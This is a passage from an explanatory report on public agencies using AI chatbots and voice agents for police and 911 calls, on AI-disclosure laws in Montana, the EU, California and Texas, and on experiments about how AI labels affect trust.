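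The forces also told Reading Today that Bobbi supports the equivalent of 14,000 public contacts a year. At 200 conversations a day, Bobbi would have 73,000 a year. If the 14,000 are contacts that staff would otherwise have handled, they are only about a fifth of that total. The other conversations may have come from people who would never have called, which could be a benefit. One mother who hadn't wanted to bother the police asked Bobbi about her son's problems at school, and afterward sent a handwritten note of thanks.

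A chat can also count as "resolved" when the user gets a wrong answer or gives up, as long as staff don't have to step in. Salesforce reports a satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5 and 93 percent positive feedback, but a shopkeeper might also have been satisfied when MyCity wrongly told him he could refuse cash. Salesforce says the other 7 percent of feedback revealed gaps that the team closed in minutes by adding articles. That speed is useful, but somebody still has to check the new articles against the law.

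The forces report that Bobbi has identified at least one high-risk incident every day and flags an average of two cases of violence against women and girls a day. These figures leave out the cases it missed, which someone could count only by reading the conversations it did not pass to a person.

Other British forces are giving AI more to do. In September 2026, Cambridgeshire Police started a pilot in which residents report some non-emergency crimes through a conversation with AI (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). A mistake in that conversation could leave a victim's report incomplete, so the system should show the victim the finished report and ask for corrections before filing it.

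A national AI system will screen calls to 101, the non-emergency police number. The Home Office says that 101 receives about 20 million calls a year, a fifth of them meant for councils and other services. The new system will redirect those callers without connecting them to a call handler, and should save up to £8.5 million a year, according to *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026). During the pilot it reportedly screened out a report of a missing umbrella and a request for a lift. The umbrella report is safe to dismiss, but a good call handler would ask why someone needed a lift, because a person who asks the police for one late at night may be stranded or trying to get away from somebody.

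### Voice agents on American non-emergency lines

American dispatch centers adopted voice agents mainly because the same people answer emergency and routine calls. In Phoenix, many callers with routine business gave up after long waits, according to the City of Phoenix's *Vice Mayor Ann O'Brien leads charge to modernize public safety*. The city launched an agent that speaks 36 languages in August 2025. Colorado Springs followed in September 2026, according to *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls* (Smith, 2026), and Boulder's police announced an agent named Ashley in October.

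Most of these agents answer simple questions, text links to callers and route calls to the right office. In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, the agent asks callers who want to pay a parking ticket where it was issued, then transfers them to that office, according to Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls*. Other agents also take reports. Dispatchers in Akron, Ohio, review the information that the city's agent, Ava, collects, according to *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls*, so a person checks it before officers rely on it.

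The agencies publish many figures on volume. The figures for Salem come from Norcross, those for Volusia County from FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, and those for Lake County from CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

| Center | Reported result | What the figure can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Salem, Oregon | Ava handled 60.7 percent of calls after about a month, against a target of 40 percent | Whether callers got the right answer |
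| Volusia County, Florida | Ava resolved 98.5 percent of non-emergency reports | Whether callers agreed that the matter was resolved |
| Lake County, Indiana | Ava handled more than 35,000 calls within months | How many of those callers needed a person |

The Volusia figure comes from Aurelian and the sheriff's office, which both have an interest in its being high. A target for the share of calls the AI handles also creates a bad incentive, because a manager can raise that share by making the transfer triggers less sensitive. Agencies should report transfers that came too late alongside the calls the AI completed.

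A dispatch official quoted by Police1 said that a few callers become frustrated when they realize they are talking to an AI agent. They can ask for a dispatcher, but then have to wait in the queue, which penalizes them for trying the agent first. A fairer system would put callers in the human queue as soon as they called and let them talk to the agent while they waited.

Two centers tested their agents publicly before relying on them. Fairfax County (2025), in Virginia, ran a limited one-day test on calls that needed no police, fire or medical response, and made any expansion depend on the results. Salt Lake County's center invited residents to try its agent and help choose its voice two weeks before a launch set for December 4, 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. Volunteers testing an agent for an afternoon won't reproduce a real night of calls,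 but they may use accents and phrasings that the vendor never tried.

### Emergency calls

On 911 lines, the case for a human voice is much stronger. A caller may be panicking, whispering or unsure of the address. The call taker has to work out what is happening, send help and perhaps talk the caller through chest compressions, and nobody can correct a mistake the next morning. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, warns that speech recognition may also fail on accents and dialects its training didn't cover. JGPR's Statement treats emergency centers as "sacrosanct" and bars software from speaking to callers.

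New Orleans has broken that rule since the fall of 2023, for a reason worth considering. Its 911 director, Karl Fasold, said that each car crash brings 20 or more calls, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. The vendor's co-founder told GovTech that someone calling about a heart attack then has to wait behind them. For example, if 20 crash calls arrive together and five call takers each spend 90 seconds per call, a heart-attack caller behind them waits six minutes.

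The New Orleans 911 tool answers a call only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of an already reported crash, according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). It gives the location and asks whether the call is about that crash. Any answer except "yes", in any language, sends the caller back to the queue for a human operator. The tool tells callers who say yes that the center knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information. Otherwise they may hang up.

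This is a good design because most misunderstandings send the caller to a person. The dangerous error is a mistaken yes, because a driver who sees a second collision 150 meters up the road might assume it is the one the center already knows about, say yes and hang up. The district says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but its explanation gives no error rate. The district should publish one, including how often callers said yes about a different incident.

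Even this narrow use alarmed people. In late July 2026 the Shreveport Times ran a story under a headline that AI would answer New Orleans 911 calls "instead of a human", and the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek published similar stories before the Shreveport paper corrected its own in August, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Fasold's staff had to counter fears that nobody would pick up. An agency planning a similar system should explain it to residents before the press reports on it, because people who expect a machine may hesitate to call.

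AI can also assist the call taker in the background, which the Statement permits. The Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* describes a tool that can flag words like "cardiac arrest" or "shooting" so that a dispatcher can send responders while the call taker is still asking questions. The caller still talks to a person, who can catch what the software misses.

These tools also need testing, because one might recognize cardiac arrest less reliably in some voices than in others. Help could then arrive later for those callers, and nobody on the call would notice. In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department that using AI on 911 medical calls could bring racial or gender bias into life-or-death decisions. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but they apparently "went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's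 *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*.

### The terms on which each side could accept one

Much of the case for live systems rests on what happens without them. Salem's center left non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. Salt Lake County gets 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, of which about 70 percent, or 420,000, are routine. At three minutes each, the routine calls take 21,000 hours to answer, about the work of a dozen full-time employees. Santa Maria, California, a smaller place, will pay about $305,000 for three years of a voice agent (White, 2026, *AI to assist Santa Maria Police with nonemergency calls*). In a town that can't hire a night clerk, the alternative to a machine at midnight is no answer at all, rather than a careful human reply.

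Another benefit is that a machine can answer in many languages. Salem's agent speaks 45, and its dispatchers would otherwise have to call an interpreter. But an agency with no reviewer who speaks Somali could give wrong answers in Somali for months without knowing it.

People who want a human to handle every message have the better argument when an answer affects someone's safety, money or legal rights. A clerk who isn't sure can ask a colleague, and a clerk's mistake usually reaches only one resident. Their argument is weaker for routine questions, such as those about office hours, where a human-only rule mostly makes people wait longer and takes dispatchers away from callers who need judgment.

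A live system could be acceptable if it answers only questions where a wrong answer would do little harm and the resident can easily check it, and if residents can reach a person with one request without losing their place in the queue. The agency should also have to publish what its reviewers found, including the emergencies the system missed, and not just a satisfaction score. It must tell residents from the start that a machine is answering, whether or not a law requires it.

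Supporters of live systems would have to accept some limits in return. Questions about fees, deadlines and legal rights would be answered with fixed text or by a person. The agency would add a language only once it had someone to review calls in it, although emergency transfers should work in every language from the first day. The system should also have an end date, so that managers have to show its error figures to keep it running. An employee on every shift should be able to stop the system from answering questions on a topic within minutes.

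The terms should be stricter for 911. Software may assist the call taker, but it may speak to a caller only when every operator is busy, and only to sort out repeat reports of a known incident. If there is any doubt, the call should go to a person. An agency that can't say how often its tool has wrongly let a caller hang up isn't ready to use it for 911 calls.

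## Telling the public that AI was used

An agency should tell residents plainly when a chatbot is answering them, but it is harder to decide what to disclose about a press release that someone has checked. Once the information officer has corrected the Eastbrook draft, someone still has to decide whether the release needs an AI label, a notice that AI produced or helped produce it.

Guilfoil's oversight and notice rules apply together, so an agency must tell residents about the AI even if a person has thoroughly checked the text. Montana and the European Union let an agency leave the label off published text that a person has reviewed. California has no explicit exception for reviewed text, but its labeling requirement covers far fewer messages.

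### Montana

Under Montana Code Annotated's *Required disclosures by government entities* (2025), a government entity that publishes AI-produced material must disclose that AI was used if the material "is not reviewed by a human in an appropriate responsible position". The entity does not have to disclose this if such a person reviewed the material. The law covers state and local government, so it applies to a county sheriff's Facebook page as well as to the governor's website.

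The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), which created this rule, defines the reviewer as a state officer or public employee who has reasonable training in the uses and limits of AI and is in a position to modify or reject its use. That rules out a vendor's staff and any employee who has to post whatever the chief sends.

But the reviewer doesn't have to know anything about the subject. An employee who had taken a course on AI but never opened the dispatch log could approve the Eastbrook draft with the burglary still listed on Alder Street. The act doesn't define "reviewed", so an agency could argue that a quick read is enough. It also doesn't specify how much of a text AI must write before the material counts as AI-produced, so Montana agencies have the same threshold problem as Seattle's.

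Montana treats chatbots differently. An agency must disclose that a public interface uses AI, even if a human reviews the output. Read literally, this covers a chat window in which a clerk approves every AI-drafted reply, because the interface still "uses" AI.

Some messages need human review even with a label. HB 178 also requires a trained employee to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. A benefits chatbot that tells an applicant she doesn't qualify may well be making such a decision, and a notice at the top of the chat wouldn't make it lawful to skip the review.

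Police get a narrow exemption from both disclosure duties. It applies to a peace officer who is investigating crimes, when disclosure may

- endanger someone's life or physical safety,
- lead a suspect to flee,
- lead someone to destroy or tamper with evidence,
- expose potential witnesses to intimidation, or
- otherwise seriously jeopardize an investigation or unduly delay a trial.

A detective who uses an AI persona to chat with a suspected trafficker could clearly rely on this. An information officer who announces an arrest usually couldn't, because announcing an arrest isn't investigating, and an AI label seems unlikely to make anyone flee. But the word "may" leaves the judgment largely to the officer, and the statute doesn't require a supervisor's approval or a written reason.

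### The EU's test for published text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, covers deployers, meaning organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. These include public authorities. Deployers must disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has also undergone human review or editorial control.

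The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained these terms in guidelines annexed to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). It approved the content on July 20 and said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission's page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and, after an update on November 5, offered them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they show what national regulators are likely to expect.

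An agency first has to decide whether it is publishing the text. Under the European Commission's guidelines, text is published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. That includes a release on a police website but not a letter to one resident, because the guidelines treat private correspondence, even for work, as unpublished. They don't address a form letter that a water utility sends to 20,000 households. Each copy has one addressee, but thousands of unrelated people receive the same text, so a cautious utility would treat the letter as published.

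A law about public information can reasonably exclude letters, but a letter can matter more to its reader than any public post. A resident who gets an AI-drafted letter about an unpaid fee has no right under Article 50(4) to know how the agency wrote it. But if an AI system writes and sends the message by itself, the Act's separate rule on interactive systems may apply. The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an AI agent's email as one example of a proper notice.

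The text must also inform the public, which means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, and it must deal with a matter of public interest. The Commission's list of such matters includes public administration and services, law enforcement, public security and public health. Almost everything a police department posts would qualify, except for occasional messages such as holiday greetings.

Two of the Commission's examples show how the waiver applies to storm warnings. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated warning on social media without human review must label it. A civil protection agency does not have to label an AI-generated safety warning if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility for it.

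The official must engage with the content before approving it. Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power in practice. An agency can't rely on a spelling check, an automated review, a policy that nobody applies or a quick approval by someone who hasn't considered the content.

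The EU's definition is much better than Montana's, which requires the reviewer to understand AI. The EU requires the reviewer to understand the subject, and only someone who does would notice that the garage is on Alder Court. The seven-step check of the Eastbrook release would meet the EU standard, but a read for tone, such as the mayor of Bellingham described, wouldn't. For a flood warning, the read-aloud check would probably be enough if the agency had already reviewed the template, though the guidelines don't cover templates.

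An agency can lose the waiver if someone uses AI to "modify, supplement, or reformulate" a text after sign-off, because the agency must then treat the result as AI-generated. Suppose a colleague asks Copilot to cut the approved Eastbrook release down to a social media post, and Copilot drops "on suspicion of". The department would have to label the post or review it too. The Commission limits this rule to "substantive" changes, so fixing a comma shouldn't trigger it.

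Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Either an official or the agency as a whole can hold it. The public should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them, but the guidelines allow this information to appear in a website's terms and conditions, where few people who doubt a press release will think to look.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives more detail. It is voluntary, and Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan led its section on labels. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Signatories who rely on the waiver need a written policy, except for media companies, which may use their existing editorial procedures. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever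 holds editorial responsibility and describe the organization's review steps and staff. Signatories must also publish the contact details.

The code expressly exempts agencies from documenting each review, so an agency can leave the label off a release without keeping any evidence that someone checked it. This saves busy offices work, but it makes misuse of the waiver hard to detect.

The duty to label AI-written text doesn't apply, even without human review, where the law authorizes the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's example is an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. The law must specify the purposes and circumstances of the use and protect other people's rights, but it doesn't have to name the AI system. The exception depends on the purpose, so a police recruitment post wouldn't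 qualify.

The terrorism example is hard to defend as a model for practice. A false warning could send a crowd running, and labeling the warning as AI-written wouldn't obviously help a criminal. The reasons for keeping an undercover operation secret don't apply to a public warning. Even if the law lets a police force post such a warning unreviewed, an officer should read it first.

The labeling exemption for human-reviewed text does not cover images. Article 50(4) requires a label on a deep fake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If police in an EU country posted a photo like Westbrook's, they would probably have to label it even if officers had reviewed it, though they could leave the reviewed text beside it unlabeled.

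The duty also applies to prepared messages that AI generated before August 2 if an agency publishes them later. A storm template generated in June therefore needs either a label or a genuine review before its first use this winter.

### California's duty and its gap

California's *Government Code section 11549.66* applies to state agencies and departments that use generative AI "to directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits". It does not cover cities, counties or their police departments. A covered agency must tell the person that generative AI produced the communication and explain, directly or through a link, how to contact a human employee.

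The statute specifies in unusual detail where the disclaimer must appear. Letters and emails must display it prominently at the start. Chatbots must display it throughout the conversation, and videos throughout the video. In a phone call, the system must say it at the start and again at the end. The second announcement is sensible because it gives a caller who was distracted at the beginning another chance to hear the disclaimer before acting on the advice.

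The law requires an agency to describe how to reach an employee, but it doesn't require anyone to answer within a particular time. *SB 896* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version of the bill that called for "clear instructions" on contacting a person. The final law requires only "information". The earlier version also covered any direct communication with a person, but legislators later limited the bill to communications about services and benefits.

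It isn't clear whether a caseworker's review removes the duty to include a disclaimer. The section contains no exception for reviewed messages, and it mentions letters, which suggests that an AI-written benefits letter needs a disclaimer even if a caseworker approved it. But an agency could argue that the caseworker is communicating and AI only helped with the draft. A state agency that wants to be safe should include the disclaimer.

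Press releases and social media posts generally fall outside the law because they address the public rather than a particular person. A state health department could have AI write a post about contaminated water without telling anyone. Assembly member Ta introduced AB 2412 in February 2026 to close this gap. The bill's texts and committee analyses, collected in CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026), show how its meaning changed.

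In April, the bill covered all AI communication with the public, including general announcements. The Assembly's privacy committee understood it to require a disclosure on any public-facing material that used generative AI "in the drafting", such as press releases and social media posts. That was close to Guilfoil's notice rule. Another committee expected the cost to be minor because agencies could mostly comply by reconfiguring existing systems. That would work for a chatbot, but a press officer who drafts in Copilot has to remember to add the label every time.

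The Assembly passed the bill 73–0 in May. On June 16, Ta amended it to cover only the use of AI "instead of a natural person" to address an individual or make a public announcement, and to expressly exclude using AI to help draft a communication. A traffic alert that software wrote and posted by itself would have needed a disclaimer, but an AI-drafted release that an information officer edited would not.

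The amendment would have brought California's rule much closer to Montana's, but with a weaker condition. Montana's waiver requires a trained employee to review the text. Under AB 2412, an agency could have said that AI merely "assisted" whenever a person asked for the draft and sent it. If the Kingsland ordinances had been state announcements, they would have counted as assisted drafting on that reading.

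The bill didn't become law. Ta canceled its final committee hearing, set for June 26, and the legislature didn't vote on it again before the session closed (covered in the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*). The 2024 duty therefore remains unchanged, including its gap.

### Notices on chatbots and voice agents

The rules are much more consistent for systems that answer the public live. People decide what to ask, how much to reveal and whether to double-check based on who they think is answering.

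In the EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to make sure the system tells people by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. This is usually a vendor, but an agency that builds its own chatbot is also a provider.

The provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this exception so strictly that a public agency can hardly use it. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the system, the provider can't assume that they will recognize it as AI. The law-enforcement exception doesn't cover police chatbots and hotlines through which the public can report crimes either. If an EU country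 introduced a crime reporting system like Cambridgeshire's, users would have to be told that they are dealing with AI.

Under the guidelines, it also isn't enough to put a notice in the terms and conditions or to state generally that a website's services use AI. The word "assistant" is too ambiguous, and "uses LLMs" isn't clear enough because many people won't know that the term means large language models. A voice agent with a human name, like Ava or Ashley, needs an explicit statement that it is AI.

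One clear notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about legal help, health or complaints, or those with people in distress. The system must also identify itself as AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

Under the EU rules, an agency doesn't have to tell a resident that an employee used AI to write a chat reply if the employee is the main person the resident is talking to and properly reviews and sends the reply. It isn't enough that an employee could have stepped in. If Bobbi's operators worked in the EU, they could use AI suggestions without a notice after taking over a chat, as long as they checked what they sent.

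The two most detailed sets of rules on placement compare as follows. The EU column combines the Commission's guidelines with the code of practice.

| Medium | California state agencies | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or email to one person | At the start, if it concerns services or benefits | No label if a person sends it; an AI agent's email can carry one at the top |
| Chatbot | On display throughout | At the start, with reminders in riskier conversations |
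| Phone call | Spoken at the start and end | Spoken at the start, with reminders in longer calls where appropriate |
| Press release or post | Generally none | Near the headline or at the top, unless someone has reviewed the text |
| Video | On display throughout | For a deep fake, at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals |

California's approach is better for chatbots. A resident may leave a chat open for an hour and forget the greeting, and a permanent line above the text box is easy to add. For phone calls, an agency could combine the two approaches by giving the notice at the start, before any transfer and at the end.

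Texas's HB 149, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system, before or at the time of the interaction. Agencies must do this even if it would be obvious to a reasonable person, a case the EU exempts. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but agencies may provide it through a link to another page, which some residents won't open. The requirement doesn't cover press releases.

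Kentucky's 2025 law, SB 4, is broader. It requires state agencies to post a clear disclaimer when they use AI to make decisions about people or businesses, or to produce information that people and businesses can access. The second requirement could well cover a state police press release, so SB 4 is closer to Guilfoil's notice rule than the other laws are.

Official guidance in Canada and the United Kingdom also favors openness, though ignoring it doesn't in itself breach a statute. Canada's guide tells federal institutions to identify content produced by generative AI and to notify people who are dealing with an AI tool. The UK government's AI playbook advises public bodies to be open about where they use AI and to identify automated replies, such as a chatbot's. Both clearly cover chatbots, but Canada's guide applies more directly to press releases.

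### One release and one chatbot answer

Suppose that AI drafts the Eastbrook arrest release, an information officer checks it against the records, and the department takes responsibility for it. The department's website also has a chatbot, which tells a resident how to get a copy of a crash report without anyone reviewing the answer first. The table assumes that each rule applies to the department, although California's rule covers only state agencies, such as the Highway Patrol.

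| Rule | Reviewed press release | Unreviewed chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guilfoil's rules | Label | Notice, and the oversight rule may forbid the answer |
| Montana | No label, if the reviewer had AI training and could reject the draft | Notice |
| EU AI Act | No label on the text, but an AI-altered photo would probably need one | Notice at the start |
| California | No label, because it is a general announcement | Notice throughout, and a route to an employee |
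| Texas HB 149 | No label under this law | Notice, even if the AI is obvious |

All the rules require a notice for the chatbot. An agency that operates in several places, or a vendor that sells to many agencies, could satisfy every rule with a permanent, plainly worded notice and a button for reaching an employee.

Only Guilfoil clearly requires a label on the release. None of the four laws in the table requires one. Montana and the EU would require a label if the information officer hadn't reviewed the release, while California and Texas don't regulate announcements of this kind.

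### Whether review should replace the label

The waiver has the advantage of encouraging agencies to check their text. Many agencies would rather not put an AI label on their releases, and the Montana and EU rules let them omit it if a qualified person reviews the text. That review is what residents need most. If every AI-assisted release had to carry the same label, the public could not use the label to tell which agencies had checked their facts.

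There is also a fair argument that disclosure is unnecessary. Departments don't usually disclose that an intern wrote the first draft of a press release or that a communications officer wrote the chief's quotation. Readers hold the department responsible for the whole text. If a person has traced every claim to a record and can defend it, whether AI wrote the first draft may seem equally unimportant.

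Readers can't see whether staff reviewed an AI draft. Suppose a department publishes 100 posts, of which AI drafted 60. Staff properly review 45 of those, label 5 of the other 15 and wrongly leave 10 unlabeled. The 95 unlabeled posts then consist of 40 that people wrote, 45 reviewed AI drafts and 10 AI drafts that nobody properly reviewed. Readers can't identify those 10, which make up about one in ten of the unlabeled posts.

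The agency also judges its own review. Young's survey suggests that many workplaces review AI content less consistently than this, so the 45 in this example is generous. An outsider who suspects a violation has to prove that the check was superficial or never happened, which is much harder than proving that someone used ChatGPT. The EU's strict definition of review helps only if someone can find out what the reviewer did.

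Labeling also serves a different purpose from review, which is meant to keep the department from publishing errors such as the wrong street. Labels show residents how the department communicates with them, which some will want to know even when every fact is right. According to the code of practice, its labels aren't meant to indicate whether content is trustworthy, so finding a text trustworthy isn't enough reason on its own to remove the label.

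An agency should therefore do both whenever it uses AI for more than correcting spelling or trimming sentences. Adding a line to a press release takes very little effort. Stating on the label whether someone checked the text answers the best objection, which is that a blanket label hides the difference between checked and unchecked text.

Short emergency warnings can reasonably omit the AI label. A phone alert has room for little more than the street, the time and the instruction, which residents need first. If an official has approved the alert or its template, the agency can put the label on the full version on its website. Montana and EU rules would both allow this if a qualified person had properly reviewed the text.

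### What the label should say

A useful label tells the reader what AI did, what people did and who is responsible. "This content may contain AI-generated material" fails on all three counts. For the Eastbrook release, the department could write:

> AI wrote the first draft of this release. Our staff checked it against police records. The public information office is responsible for its accuracy and can be reached at 555-0143.

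The disclosure can go directly under the headline, one of the positions the code of practice suggests for unreviewed text. Naming the office protects a junior employee from angry calls while giving residents someone to contact. The office should know which employee is the responsible author and be able to put a reporter in touch with that person.

The second sentence must be true of the particular release. If the department pastes it under every release, it will have the same problem as the Arizona state police's standard disclaimer. If nobody has checked the draft, the sentence should say "No employee has checked this text". Having to type those words gives an information officer a good reason to check the draft.

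The agency also shouldn't use the label to shift the risk of mistakes to the reader, the way New York City did with the warning on its MyCity chatbot. It is fair to warn that AI can make mistakes, but the agency has to remain responsible for them.

Other uses need different wording. For a translation, the label could say that AI translated the notice from English and that a fluent speaker corrected it. The label should be in the language of the translation, because a resident who reads only Vietnamese can't read an English one. The code of practice is weak on this point. Its standard icon uses the English letters "AI" unless national language law prevents it, and the code allows an English disclaimer on audio in another language.

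A label on an altered image should be part of the image itself, since people share photos without their captions. The EU offers icons that anyone may use for free, with the word "generated" or "modified" beside the letters "AI". In user tests in several member states, the versions with a word were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The code also encourages publishers to say what AI changed. This is important for police photos because "modified" alone doesn't tell viewers whether AI brightened the background or redrew the seized items. A department shouldn't post a photo with redrawn items as evidence at all.

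For the chatbot, the department could keep this above the text box throughout the conversation:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a police employee. No one checks its answers before you see them. The Eastbrook Police Department is responsible for this service. Type "person" at any time to reach an employee. In an emergency, call 911.

On the phone, a shorter version has to convey the same information, because a caller won't listen to five sentences. "This is an AI system, not a person. Say 'dispatcher' at any time to reach one" takes about five seconds to say. When an employee takes over a call or chat, the employee should say so and give a name, because a resident who has just typed something painful to a machine will want to know that a person is now reading it.

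## What an AI label does to trust

Eastbrook's label would tell residents that AI wrote the first draft of the arrest release and that staff checked it. Guilfoil predicts that this openness will protect trust, because residents turn against an agency once they feel misled. An information officer might still worry that readers will notice only the mention of AI and trust the release less. In University at Albany's *Ask an Expert* (2026), researcher Mila Gascó-Hernández also gives transparency as the short answer to how governments can use AI without losing trust, but she calls that answer "overly simplistic".

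Both predictions can hold if a label lowers trust slightly and the discovery of unlabeled AI use lowers it much more. Suppose labeling AI-assisted releases lowers trust in the department by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a news story about unlabeled ones lowers it by 15. Hiding the AI use then loses more trust on average if the chance of discovery is above 3/15, or 20 percent. If each release has a 1 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered rises above 20 percent with the 23rd release (1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21).

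These figures are invented, and they assume that the department loses the 3 points only once, not with every label. But an agency runs a higher risk of discovery than most writers because it publishes constantly and its chat logs may be public records. Reporters learned about Everett, Bellingham and Kingsland from such logs.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers have run many experiments on AI text and trust, but they don't all ask the same question.

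| What researchers compare | The Eastbrook equivalent | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI text and human text, with no labels | A release that a model rewrote and one that it didn't | Whether people like the AI's wording |
| The same text with and without a label | One release, labeled for half its readers | Whether the label changes how people judge it |
| "Written by AI" and "drafted with AI and reviewed by a named person" | Two different labels on one release | Whether better wording softens the effect |
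| Disclosure and later exposure | A label from the start, or a news story a month later | Whether hiding AI costs more than admitting it |

A vendor could truthfully tell a police chief that citizens trust AI-assisted replies more, without mentioning that those citizens didn't know AI was involved.

### Replies that citizens didn't know AI had rewritten

In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2026) took 20 real exchanges from a Chinese message board where residents write to local officials, and had GPT-4o rewrite the officials' replies to be clearer, politer and more empathetic. Then 220 citizens each rated three rewritten and three original replies on six five-point scales, for a total of 1,320 evaluations.

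The rewritten replies scored higher on all six measures. Politeness rose by 0.34 points, satisfaction with the content by 0.28, empathy and trust in government by 0.27 each, the feeling of being heard by 0.24, and clarity by about 0.1.

The raters didn't know that AI had modified any of the replies, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to a label. The prompt asked for politeness and empathy, so the higher scores partly confirm that the model followed instructions. The raters judged answers to other people's problems and couldn't tell whether the answers were true. Nearly three-quarters of them were 35 or younger, and more than nine in ten lived in cities. The result is good evidence that AI can improve the tone of a reply whose facts came from an official, at least for readers like these.

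The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes experiments in which Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested AI-written replies from legislators. Each participant saw three replies involving AI: one that a person wrote with AI support, one that AI wrote under strong human oversight, and one that AI wrote alone. They also saw either an ordinary human reply or generic boilerplate. The researchers told some groups which replies AI had drafted. When asked whether they could trust the legislator, participants rated the boilerplate poorly and the AI-assisted replies higher, particularly those with human involvement.

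This choice is realistic for a busy office, where the alternative to an AI draft is often a form letter. But the human-written boilerplate was also generic, so its poor result doesn't mean that people prefer AI. A clerk with twenty minutes to answer the actual question would probably do better than the form letter too. Kreps and Jakesch tested quality separately in a second experiment, which compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones.

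### The same text with and without a label

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to an agency's own posts. They showed 1,500 American adults four messages from the Instagram account of the CDC, the main US public health agency. One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a denial that the CDC had used it. A third group saw a notice that AI had edited the message, and a fourth saw a notice that AI had generated it. A fifth group learned about the AI only after reading all four posts.

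Showing people an AI notice at the start made the posts less credible to them and cut the information they retained by 17 percent. As far as the researchers knew, AI had made none of the posts, so the notice alone caused the difference. People who saw no notice didn't suspect AI.

The loss of learning is more worrying than the lower rating. A reader who would normally remember six facts from a health notice would remember about five. Long and colleagues used posts on subjects that few people feel strongly about, such as hearing loss and strep throat. A resident reading about a flood on her own street may pay closer attention, but they didn't test that.

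A larger British experiment found a smaller penalty. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but didn't change support for it.

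The label lowered trust less among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The published figures imply a drop of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it, so much of the effect may have come from unfamiliarity with the technology. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the drop could well be smaller today.

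Other experiments found no clear penalty for AI labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies that were labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the arguments. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so inattention can't explain the result.

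In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults short texts about nutrition, with or without a note that ChatGPT wrote them. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found no consistent AI penalty to the credibility of news. Most effects were null or depended on other conditions.

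The penalty seems larger when researchers ask about the person who used AI. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust fell by 16 percent when a professor disclosed grading with AI, investors' trust in a firm by 18 percent when its ads disclosed AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20 percent. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, cites a similar result from a study by Rae, in which readers trusted the quality of labeled text as much as before but thought less of the writer's qualifications and effort.

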